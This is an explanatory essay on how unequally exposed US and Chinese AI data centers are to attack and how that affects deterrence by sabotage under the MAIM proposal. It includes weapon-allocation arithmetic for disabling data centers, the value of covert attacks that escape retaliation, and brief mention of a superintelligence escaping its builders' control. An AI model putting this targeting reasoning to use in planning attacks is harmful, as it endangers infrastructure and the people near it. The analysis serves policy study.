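# Unequal exposure of rival AI infrastructures and the stability of deterrence

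## AI compute, first strikes and deterrence by sabotage

Advanced AI systems are trained and run on specialized chips housed in data centers, which together are called compute. An enemy could attack those data centers. States differ in their exposure to such an attack, meaning how much AI capability they would lose and for how long. A state's exposure depends on how concentrated its compute is, whether the enemy can reach it, how well the state defends it and how fast the state can replace what it loses. Asymmetric exposure is a marked difference in exposure between two rivals.

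The subject entered strategic debate when Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that great powers could deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage one another's AI projects. In 2026, data centers came under armed attack in the Gulf states and in the war between Russia and Ukraine. A threat that restrains two equally exposed rivals may work quite differently when one is more exposed than the other. To see why, it helps to know what a large data center is and what strategists mean by a few common terms.

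### What a frontier AI data center contains

The computing happens on accelerators, chips that perform many simple arithmetic operations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, though Google and Amazon design their own accelerators. Chips working on the same model must constantly exchange results, so engineers pack them tightly into cabinets and connect them with a fast internal network. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, one standard Nvidia cabinet is a little over two meters tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts. That is about as much power as 100 American homes use and ten times what a cabinet in an ordinary data center draws. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips, and large chillers outside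 the building release the heat into the air. Electricity comes from the public grid, on-site power plants or both, with generators (usually diesel) as backup.

The usual measure of a site's size is the electric power its computers can draw. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest known site in November 2026 could draw about 1,037 megawatts. Amazon runs it for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Colossus 2, from Elon Musk's company xAI, followed at about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent to the sites' figures.

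Sites on this scale are recent. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since mid-2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven months. Computing capacity has grown faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt.

Few countries can supply the electricity that AI computing needs at the largest scale. Epoch AI expects American AI data centers to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 percent of American power generation and 2.5 percent of China's, but roughly half of France's and 90 percent of Britain's. France or Britain can still host a few very large sites, but most of the world's compute is likely to be in countries whose grids are large enough to power it.

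### Training, serving and the time it takes to rebuild

Companies use these sites both to train models and to serve them to users. Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers over a vast quantity of data. Epoch AI calculates that a 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to repeat the training of Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Developers finish such a job in a practical time by dividing it among many thousands of chips. These chips must stay synchronized, so keeping them in one place is simplest. A developer can split a training run across several sites, but the connections between them add points of failure. Epoch AI's best guess in late 2025 was that single-site training would remain the norm for two years, though it called this far from clear.

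Serving a model to users, or inference, is easier to spread across sites than training. Each request occupies a small part of a site, and distance hardly matters. A signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model that produces 100 words a second needs about ten seconds for a thousand-word answer. A company that lost one site could send its users' requests to another if it had spare machines there. Losing a very large site would therefore tend to hurt training more than serving. It would not necessarily destroy the model, because a finished model is a file and its owner can keep copies elsewhere, but the owner would lose capacity to run the model and train its successor.

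A data center's size alone does not show how much an attack on it would put at stake, because a large site may not be devoted to a single training run. In late 2025, thirteen large American sites accounted for only about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents (computing power expressed as a number of Nvidia H100 chips) delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. An attacker could therefore, in principle, stop the biggest training runs and leave most of the world's AI chips working.

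Any data centers the attacker did destroy would take a long time to rebuild, and they cannot be moved out of danger because they depend on their power connections and cooling plants. The Abilene campus covers 875 acres, and Epoch AI estimates that it costs $32 billion and takes a few thousand workers about two years to build. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reported that the large facilities Epoch AI tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation. Epoch AI assumes that about 150 days of this fall between the completion of the roof and first operation, while workers fit out the interior, install the cabinets and connect the network. Builders in a hurry can be much faster, and xAI reportedly built its first Colossus site in 122 days.

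All these figures describe new construction in peacetime, so they are only a rough guide to replacement time, the months needed to restore lost capacity, including new chips, power equipment and buildings. Rebuilding on a damaged site might take less time because the state might keep the land, the permits and part of the grid connection. But if the state had lost access to its chip supplier, it might finish the buildings on time and still lack the chips to restore capacity.

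### Denial, punishment and striking first

Deterrence means discouraging an attack or some other unwelcome act. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, gives the example of a car owner who installs a camera and leaves nothing valuable on the seat, so that thieves look elsewhere. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm in return, as when a nuclear power promises to destroy an attacker's cities if its own are destroyed. The distinction affects what a state buys and where it puts it. In RAND's *Deterring Russia and Iran*, the ability to reinforce a region quickly signals denial, while extra strike forces signal punishment. For data centers, air defense is a form of denial, while retaliation in kind, or attacking the attacker's data centers in return, is a form of punishment.

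Strategists also distinguish two motives for striking first. A state strikes preventively to stop a rival from growing stronger, when it does not expect the rival to attack soon. American officials considered such a strike against China's nuclear program in the 1960s, a case that Hendrycks and colleagues cite. A state strikes preemptively when it believes the rival is about to attack, as when an air force bombs enemy planes that it thinks are fueling for a raid. The distinction depends on how soon the attacker expected to be attacked. Outsiders can seldom check this, and a government that has struck preventively has good reason to claim that it was preempting.

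Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Two states with nuclear missiles on hidden submarines come close to it, because neither could disarm the other by shooting first. If their only nuclear forces were bombers on open runways, each would know that the first to attack might escape retaliation and that the other knew this too, so either could start a war solely out of fear of being attacked first.

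### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is about the approach of superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

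The argument is that rivals would fear two outcomes if one state came close to building such a system. The state could keep control and use the system to overpower everyone else, or it could lose control and the system could endanger everyone, including the builder. Both possibilities give rivals reason to interfere, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* adds that the threat of interference might be enough to deter the project. Promises of good behavior would do little to reassure rivals. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues in reply to critics that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances that a superintelligence would serve only peaceful purposes.

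Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research and development fully autonomously and each generation designs the next. The first state to achieve this might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. They treat recursion as a usable red line, past which rivals would be justified in disrupting the project. They think deterrence can work without spelling out every threshold in advance, and note that American generals have left unclear which cyberattacks on critical infrastructure would bring a nuclear response.

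The means of interference escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattack, physical attack on data centers, and finally wider hostilities that no longer concern AI alone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present physical attack as a last resort and deny that they are advocating attacks. The gradations matter to the argument because a state that starts with milder measures can show growing alarm and give its rival time to change course. Hendrycks and Khoja even say that where other communication has failed, a state can use an early act of sabotage to tell its rival that the rival has crossed a line.

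MAIM is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation. The forecast is that states will threaten or sabotage a rival's bid for dominance whether or not anyone adopts a doctrine. The recommendation is to make that unruly situation safer, and the authors suggest several ways of doing so:

- Governments should make the ladder explicit, so that a rival does not mistake a limited act of sabotage for the opening of a war.
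- They should talk to one another about which AI projects they would regard as threatening and which as acceptable.
- Large data centers should stand far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.
- States should avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that a rival could read as a drastic escalation.
- In time, inspection and other forms of verification should supplement espionage. Hendrycks and Khoja mention checks on the location of chips and AI-assisted inspection of data centers.

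The advice against heavy protection follows a nuclear precedent. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang cite, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defenses, reasoning that a well-defended state might feel free to attack. MAIM likewise relies on what their paper calls a "shared vulnerability." *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that the intended result of mutual deterrence is to slow both competitors down instead of speeding both up, as a race does.

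The nuclear comparison is misleading in one respect, as Hendrycks and Khoja stress. Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation after an attack, but a state practicing MAIM would act before it had suffered any harm, as soon as it judged a rival's project an imminent threat. The two call this preemption and liken it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. On the definitions above, much of it would be preventive, since a project can threaten to shift the balance of power even when no attack is close. The phrase "preventive sabotage" appears in the abstract of the original paper.

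MAIM is mostly a form of deterrence by denial, but an unusual one because it relies on the ability to attack. A government has less reason to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a bid for dominance if it expects a rival to wreck the project before completion. In ordinary denial, a state protects its data centers so that attacks on them fail. The two conflict because better protection weakens the threat on which MAIM depends.

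### What "mutual" requires

Critics have questioned whether the threat would stop a determined state and whether rivals could detect a dangerous project in time. A more basic condition is that the threat must be mutual. Hendrycks and Khoja write that MAIM keeps rival projects "visible and vulnerable to each other," so each side must be able both to see the other's project and to disable it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, view the idea less favorably but identify the same condition. They expect such a standoff to stay stable only while visibility and the potential for sabotage are both high. Security would have to be tight enough to keep terrorists away from AI systems but loose enough to let rival governments in. They think visibility and the potential for sabotage are probably both high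 today, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change.

Deterrence by sabotage may not work equally well in both directions. MAIM does not rely on retaliation, so it consists of two separate threats, and one can fail while the other holds. If state A can disable B's leading project but B cannot reach A's, only B has to expect sabotage if it makes a bid for dominance.

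A partial inequality could matter too. Suppose that each state can knock out half of the other's compute, but A needs one year to restore it and B needs three. The threat is mutual, but the same attack would disrupt B's computing for three times as long. One state may also have less to lose. The largest American and Chinese sites differ widely in size. In November 2026, Huawei's Horinger site in China had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. A state with a small AI sector has fewer valuable targets for an enemy to hit, but more reason to fear falling behind. Hendrycks and Khoja allow that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

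Do threats of sabotage still restrain both sides when one has far more compute within the other's reach, or would take far longer to replace what it lost? If not, which side has the stronger reason to strike first?

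## How exposure is measured, and how the United States and China compare

A simple measure of exposure combines concentration, reach, defense and replacement time. Reach here means the enemy's ability to find a site and get a weapon to it, and defense means whatever lowers the chance that the weapon then disables the site.

The first three determine the expected share of capacity lost. For each site, multiply its share of national compute by the chance that the attack disables it, then add up the results:

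expected share lost = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + sₙpₙ

Here s is a site's share and p is the chance that the attack disables it. Concentration determines s, while reach and defense determine p. If the enemy cannot reach a site, its p is zero. An attacker can disable a site without demolishing it. When Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, some of the harm came from interrupted power and water from fire-suppression systems, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

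Exposure, in months of national computing, is the expected share of compute lost multiplied by the replacement time. A country that expects to lose half its compute for ten months has an exposure of five months of its full capacity. This assumes that all the lost capacity returns at once, at the end of the ten months. If it returned at a steady rate over that time, the loss would be half as large.

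### An illustrative example

Two fictional countries, A and B, have equal amounts of compute. A keeps 60 percent at one site and 10 percent at each of four others. B keeps 10 percent at each of ten sites. An attacker has four weapons, each with a 70 percent chance of disabling its target.

Against A, the attacker does best by aiming two weapons at the large site and one at each of two small ones. The large site survives only if both weapons aimed at it fail, which has a 9 percent chance (0.3 × 0.3), so the attack has a 91 percent chance of disabling it. A's expected loss is 0.6 × 0.91 for the large site plus 0.1 × 0.7 for each of the two small ones, or about 69 percent. Against B, the attacker aims one weapon at each of four sites, and the expected loss is 4 × 0.1 × 0.7, or 28 percent.

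These figures are averages. In the worst case, A would lose 80 percent of its compute to four weapons, while B would lose 40 percent.

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much reach, defense and the number of weapons each matter. In every case the attacker chooses the best targets available.

| Assumption | A's expected loss | B's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Four weapons, each with a 70% chance | 69% | 28% |
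| Ten weapons instead of four | 93% | 70% |
| The attacker cannot reach A's large site | 28% | 28% |
| Defenses at A's large site halve each weapon's chance there | 51% | 28% |

B's dispersal helps it most against an attacker with few weapons. With ten weapons, the attacker can aim at every site B has, and the gap between the countries narrows. Putting A's large site out of reach removes A's disadvantage, even though A remains as concentrated. Defending that site helps less, partly because the attacker can aim three weapons at it instead of two.

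Replacement time can reverse the ranking. If both countries need 12 months to recover, A loses about 8.2 months of national computing in the original attack and B loses about 3.4. B becomes the more exposed country once its replacement time is more than 2.45 times A's, since 69 percent is about 2.45 times 28 percent. If A needs 12 months, that threshold is a little over 29 months. If B needed 36 months, it would lose about 10.1 months of computing against A's 8.2. A dispersed country that struggles to obtain chips can therefore be more exposed than a concentrated country that can buy them quickly.

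The formula does not account for the chance that sites fail together. If several sites depend on the same power grid, they may all fail at once, which makes a very large loss more likely even when the average loss stays the same.

### How much compute each side has

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The estimate is based on customs records and includes chips China makes itself.

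Other methods give somewhat different shares. An older Epoch AI count, based on known computing clusters, put the United States at about three-quarters and China at 15 percent in May 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China at around 11 percent, measured by electric power. Because the methods differ, the fall from 15 to 10 percent does not show that China's share shrank.

Epoch AI converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. *AI Chip Sales* describes this as an imperfect proxy based on specifications on paper, and most of its estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. The comparison probably overstates China's relative computing power, because Epoch AI judges Huawei's software to be far less mature than Nvidia's, so Huawei's chips achieve less of their theoretical speed.

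China's total compute is much less certain than America's, partly because many of its chips arrived illegally. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all Chinese compute, which implies a total of roughly two million.

The official Chinese figure is close to Epoch AI's. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported a national total of 1.88 million petaFLOPS at the end of March 2026. A petaFLOPS is a million billion operations a second, here on 16-bit numbers. An H100 performs about one petaFLOPS at that precision, so the official total is equivalent to roughly 1.9 million H100s. The agreement could be accidental, since official statistics may leave out smuggled chips and include older equipment that Epoch AI does not count.

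The official figures do not fully agree with one another either. The Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that Hu Jianbo, director of China's National Institute of Data Development, gave a total of 2.4 million petaFLOPS for the end of June. China's industry ministry gave a figure about 9 percent lower for the same date, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году*, a Russian report on China's computing plans. Earlier targets used a different unit. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) cites a Chinese goal for 2025 measured in operations on 32-bit numbers, which chips perform more slowly, so the goal is not directly comparable with the newer totals.

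Outside observers can check little of this. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems, and it leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters for lack of information. Governments may know more than they publish. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an independent attempt to estimate China's total compute, expresses hope that the US government secretly maintains a credible estimate.

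Even with these uncertainties, the American lead is large enough to affect what an attack could achieve. Based on Epoch AI's shares, the United States would have to lose about 86 percent of its compute to fall to China's level. If it lost half and China lost none, it would still have more than three times as much as China. China would therefore need an almost completely successful attack to reach parity, but much less to stop a particular project. The United States also has far more to lose in absolute terms, since it has about seven times as much compute as China.

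### Concentration

The world's largest campuses are American and growing fast. By the end of November 2026, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts, which moved it ahead of Amazon's New Carlisle site. Colossus 2 had the computing capacity of about 1.48 million H100s, and Stargate Abilene had that of about 1.02 million. New Carlisle, Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta had around 800,000 H100-equivalents each.

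The five largest campuses hold an estimated 18 percent of American AI compute, and Colossus 2 alone holds about 5 percent. These estimates assume that power is a fair guide to computing capacity and that 72 percent of the world's compute is in the United States. The five campuses account for about 28 percent of the power capacity of the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, and those sites hold an estimated 45 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Epoch AI thinks its coverage could be as low as 30 percent or as high as 78 percent, which would put the five campuses' share of American compute between 12 and 30 percent.

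The United States therefore looks much more like country B than country A. The rest of its compute is in many smaller sites, and even the large sites are far apart. Epoch AI tracks 15 large sites in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa.

Growth further reduces the national effect of losing one site. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If American compute grows at the same rate, losing 5 percent of it would return the national total to its level about three weeks earlier. A developer training a model at the lost site could be set back far longer, because its other chips may be scattered or in use.

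But American concentration may be rising slowly. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months, while new capacity worldwide has doubled every nine. If both trends continue, the largest site's share of the total will rise by about 30 percent a year. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, nearly twice the size of Colossus 2 today.

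Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025. Spreading machines over many sites protects a company against the loss of one building, but less against a cyberattack on software that all its sites share.

In 2022 China began a program called "East Data, West Computing," which moves computing work from the crowded east, where land and energy are scarce, to western regions that have plenty of both. The program established eight national hubs, five of them in the west. CGTN reported that the hubs held more than 80 percent of the country's AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026. Hu put the share at nearly 90 percent three months later.

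Those percentages overstate how concentrated China's targets are, because a hub is a region containing many separate data centers, and an attacker with conventional weapons has to hit individual buildings. At the end of 2025 a national platform monitored 1,129 computing facilities, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*, though these include many small or general-purpose sites. A better measure for AI is the number of sites with more than 10,000 accelerators each. China had built 52 of these by the end of June 2026, according to ServerNews.

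Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's large campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity and 170 megawatts of power. The site holds 3 to 4 percent of China's compute, depending on which national total is used, so it matters to China about as much as Colossus 2 does to the United States. An Alibaba site at Zhangbei had about 66,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, according to Epoch AI.

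China may already have larger sites, or may have them soon. In August 2026, the energy company Envision announced that a campus at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, had begun operating, with a planned capacity of two gigawatts. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* relays a description of the campus as the world's largest single AI computing unit. The planned capacity does not show how many chips are there now. At Horinger's ratio of chips to power, two gigawatts would support about 950,000 H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's estimated output for all of 2026. If Envision filled the campus at that ratio, a single site would hold over a quarter of Chinese compute, and China would begin to resemble country A.

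No public list of Chinese sites is complete enough to rule this out. Epoch AI relies heavily on building and air-quality permits to establish what American companies plan, and it notes that such documents are unavailable in many places. It uses a lower size threshold outside the United States to make its coverage more balanced, but most of the sites it tracks are still American. The evidence so far suggests that neither country depends heavily on one campus, though the evidence is much stronger for the United States than for China.

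### Reach and defense

Geography gives the United States its clearest advantage in a conventional war. American bombers can refuel in the air and strike at intercontinental range, as they did in June 2025 when they flew from Missouri to attack Iranian nuclear sites. The United States also has bases in Japan and Guam, and can launch conventional cruise missiles from ships, submarines and aircraft in the western Pacific.

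China built its very large force of conventional missiles mainly for targets in Asia and the western Pacific. The DF-26, one of its longer-range conventional missiles, has an estimated range of about 4,000 kilometers, enough to reach Guam. The American mainland is more than twice that distance from the Chinese coast. China has no network of bomber bases near North America. It could bring cruise missiles closer by submarine or ship, but each vessel could carry only a limited number and would have to cross an ocean that the American navy watches closely.

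China's intercontinental missiles can reach any American data center, but their known role is nuclear. Even if China fitted some with conventional explosives, American commanders watching a launch could not reliably tell them from nuclear ones, and would have to decide how to respond while believing that a nuclear attack might be under way. That risk makes these missiles a poor substitute for a conventional weapon with enough range to strike a data center.

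In the formula, p is therefore low for most sites on the American mainland in a conventional Chinese attack and higher for Chinese sites in an American attack, though nobody outside the two militaries can estimate either value reliably. In a war over Taiwan or the South China Sea, both militaries would also need the same weapons for many other targets, so far fewer would be available for data centers than each arsenal contains.

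China's westward building program probably reduces the difference somewhat. Its purpose was cheaper land and energy, but inland sites also force an attacker to fly farther over defended territory. Long-range bombers could still reach these sites, though with more difficulty. The three eastern hubs remain closer to the sea.

The American advantage depends on where American companies build. Iran can reach an American-owned site in the Gulf with drones that could never cross the Atlantic. Epoch AI's 72 percent figure counts compute located in the United States, whereas an estimate of exposure that counted American-owned compute everywhere would include sites with very different values of p.

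Distance matters much less for sabotage and cyberattack. American openness may help such an attacker, because companies announce their projects and local governments often publish the permits. Chinese records are harder to obtain, but large campuses are difficult to conceal from satellites. Epoch AI followed construction at Horinger from the land clearing in October 2023 and could tell roughly when each building began operating. Outsiders know less about how sites in both countries are used. Epoch AI says it sometimes cannot establish who uses a data center or how much of it they use, which would matter greatly to an attacker who wanted to stop a particular project.

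Public evidence is thinnest on defense. Data centers everywhere are large, immobile and usually above ground, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out, so they are hard to protect in either country. China has invested heavily in ground-based air defenses, particularly in the east, because it expects that American aircraft and missiles could reach its coast in a war. The American mainland has relied more on distance and fighter aircraft, and has comparatively few ground-based defenses against cruise missiles or drones. The United States is therefore probably more exposed once a weapon gets close, although fewer Chinese conventional weapons can get that close. It is unknown how many weapons either side would intercept near a particular data center.

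### Replacing chips and buildings

A country that loses a data center needs chips, a building, electricity and people to replace it. It can work on these at the same time, so the slowest one usually determines the replacement time. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes rivals that build up their own AI resources while trying to degrade each other's. How long each resource takes to acquire affects which ones a country invests in and which ones its rival attacks. A country with plenty of chips may still have to wait for the water or electricity to use them. The paper's model is qualitative, so it can't be used to estimate the wait, but it shows why chip production figures alone are not enough to estimate replacement time.

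Construction speed gives neither side an obvious advantage. Epoch AI finds that buildings at Horinger have taken about two years on average from the start of the shell to roughly full operation, and it estimates 550 days for a similar Huawei building at Wuhu. The large American projects mentioned earlier take from just over a year to about 3.6 years, counted from the start of work on the land. The Chinese and American figures are therefore not exactly comparable, but their ranges overlap.

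The United States and China differ far more in chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. It expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about 1.5 million, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Huawei's chips are much less powerful as well as fewer, so their combined computing power is under 4 percent of Nvidia's, and only 6 percent even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty. Google's chips widen the gap. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped the equivalent of two million H100s of them in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Huawei makes in a year.

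If either country lost a single campus, the difference in chip supply would hardly matter, because replacing the building would take much longer than replacing the chips. Nvidia makes enough chips in a little over three weeks to refill Colossus 2, and Huawei makes enough in about five weeks to refill Horinger.

If each country lost half its AI chips, China could take much longer to replace them. *Largest AI Data Center*, a 2026 analysis of Epoch AI's data, puts worldwide sales through 2025 at 20.2 million H100-equivalents. If 72 percent of those were in the United States, replacing half the American stock would require about 7.3 million. At 2026 production rates, that is nearly four months of Nvidia's output, while replacing half of China's two million would require nearly 14 months of Huawei's. Both estimates assume that all output goes to replacement, with none left for growth or other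 customers.

Huawei might not keep up even its 2026 pace. Its main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to the processor in a leading AI chip. Huawei stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory and foreign-made chip components in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei might produce about 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia through 2028. Based on Nvidia's 2026 volume, that is about 230,000 H100-equivalents a year, and replacing a million would take more than four years. The actual time should be shorter because Chinese memory production is rising, but it would still be far longer than the American replacement time.

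China could recover faster with imports, but its recovery would then depend partly on the United States. If the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The United States would be unlikely to allow such sales after attacking Chinese data centers. Russia already faces this difficulty, because the Yandex data centers that Ukraine hit in October 2026 used American-designed chips that Russia cannot easily buy again.

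*China's AI Chip Deficit* goes further, claiming that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates, which imply that a 26-fold increase would match Nvidia's entire 2026 production. Both sources put the United States far ahead, but their disagreement is a reason not to treat any one forecast of Chinese production as settled.

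China may have an advantage in available buildings. ServerNews reports that some data centers in the westward program stand idle and that their operators have had to work to sell the capacity. About 76 percent of racks around Horinger were in use, according to a figure Epoch AI cites. If some of the empty space has enough power and cooling, China could install replacement chips there without waiting two years for a new building. But much of it may be unsuitable, because older data centers often lack the electrical capacity and liquid cooling that new AI equipment needs, as Clancy and Naugle note. The United States could have the opposite problem, getting chips quickly but lacking data center space with the power to run them.

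The American advantage in chips also depends on factories in Taiwan, which make most of the world's advanced processors. If a war stopped those factories, Nvidia's peacetime output would be a poor measure of how fast the United States could recover. China would suffer too. Epoch AI used tables that trace chips through the whole economy to estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply disruptions as the United States. That estimate covers cars, phones and other goods as well as AI, so it does not show that Chinese data centers would take 2.7 times as long to replace.

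### How the comparison depends on the attack

If each country lost one large campus for two years, the measure would give similar results for both. The United States would lose about 1.2 months of national computing if it lost Colossus 2, and China would lose between 0.8 and 1 month if it lost Horinger. This difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the figures. In absolute terms, the American loss would be about 18 times as large, and Colossus 2 is used for some of the most advanced models.

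An attack that disabled half of each country's compute would probably hurt China more. If both countries needed two years to recover because of the time it takes to construct buildings, each would lose about 12 months of national computing. If China could use only high-bandwidth memory it made itself, and production stayed at 2026 levels, it would lose about 26 months. China is also more exposed to such an attack by conventional weapons, because American forces can reach far more of its territory than Chinese forces can reach of the American mainland.

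The United States would be more exposed to other kinds of attack. A saboteur or hacker can strike without a bomber, American sites are easier to learn about than Chinese ones, and a few companies control most of the machines. A Gulf campus within range of a regional enemy lacks the protection that distance gives one in Ohio. If Taiwan's chip factories also stopped, the United States could lose the rapid supply that now makes it the less exposed side after a large attack.

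## When unequal exposure gives either side a reason to strike first

Many countries could not stop a great power from destroying their data centers, but most have little to fear because the great power would gain nothing by doing so. Exposure matters when a rival also has a motive to attack, and it affects preventive and preemptive motives differently.

### Striking to slow a rival down

Suppose a state fears that a rival's AI progress will soon allow the rival to dictate terms to it. It could attack the rival's data centers to buy time. The attack pays if

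(benefit of delaying the rival) × (expected share disabled) > expected cost of retaliation

The benefit is what the delay would be worth if the attack disabled all of the rival's compute. Suppose the benefit is 50 and the cost of attacking is 20, in any common unit. In the earlier example, four weapons disabled an expected 69 percent of country A's compute and 28 percent of country B's. Striking A therefore yields about 34, which exceeds the cost, while striking B yields only 14. A and B have equal amounts of compute and are equally threatening, but A's layout makes it worth attacking. With these numbers, the attacker breaks even at an expected loss of 40 percent of the rival's compute.

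The cost of 20 depends partly on the striker's own exposure. Suppose the victim retaliates in kind, the striker also values its own compute at 50, and its other losses (sanctions, lost allies, spent weapons) come to 6. A striker as dispersed as B would lose 28 percent of its compute, worth 14, for a total cost of 20. A striker as concentrated as A would lose compute worth about 34, for a total cost of about 40, and would not gain even by attacking A. On these assumptions, a striker gains only if the victim's expected loss exceeds the striker's by more than 12 percentage points, so two equally exposed states would have no reason to attack each other, however exposed they were.

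Retaliation may not match the attack. A nuclear-armed victim can do far more harm than destroying some data centers, which could raise the attacker's loss from 20 to many times that. But a saboteur may escape retaliation altogether. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) warn that covert attacks undermine deterrence by punishment because the victim may not know whom to punish. If the attacker has a 50% chance of staying unidentified, its expected loss from retaliation falls from 20 to 10, and even B becomes worth attacking.

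In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why two states might fight rather than bargain. War destroys things they could have divided, so some settlement should usually leave both better off. But a state that is growing stronger cannot commit itself to honoring the settlement once it has the advantage. Its declining rival may fight now to avoid the terms it would have to accept later, even if it never expects an attack. Jack Levy argued in "Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War" (1987) that this motive grows with the size of the expected decline, the likelihood of a later war and the chance of winning today. He did not think it made war inevitable, since a declining state can also look for allies, rearm or make concessions.

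AI might produce an unusually large and fast shift in power, which would make promises harder to believe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this problem as a game. State A is developing powerful AI and tries to signal that it would not use the resulting military superiority to violate State B's sovereignty. B sees the signal but does not know whether A is restrained, and must decide whether to start a conflict before A gains the advantage. The game reverses an earlier game by Fearon, in which a defender tries to show that it would fight if challenged.

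The benefit in the strike condition depends on how likely B thinks it is that A is unrestrained. Suppose an unrestrained A would do B 100 units of harm, and B thinks there is an even chance that A is unrestrained. Delaying A is then worth 50 units to B. If a convincing signal of restraint from A reduced that chance to 25 percent, the benefit would fall to 25 and the expected gain from attacking a country as exposed as A would fall to about 17, which is less than the cost of 20. Such a signal is hard to send, because an unrestrained state would also send any signal that required little sacrifice.

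China currently appears to have a stronger motive than the United States to strike first, but less opportunity. It has more reason to fear falling behind, but with conventional weapons it could probably disable only a small part of American compute. In the example, a strike that disabled 5 percent, roughly the share at Colossus 2, would gain the attacker 2.5 against losses of 20. The United States could disable a much larger share of China's compute, but it is ahead, so it has less to gain from delaying China. These incentives could change if American leaders thought they were about to lose their lead, or if China found a cheap and deniable way to disrupt many American sites at once. Disabling a small share could also be enough for a rival that feared one particular training run.

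There are also reasons to doubt that states would act on the preventive motive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have gone to war for fear of a rival's decisive advantage, but says this case may differ because policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction, and because both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons.

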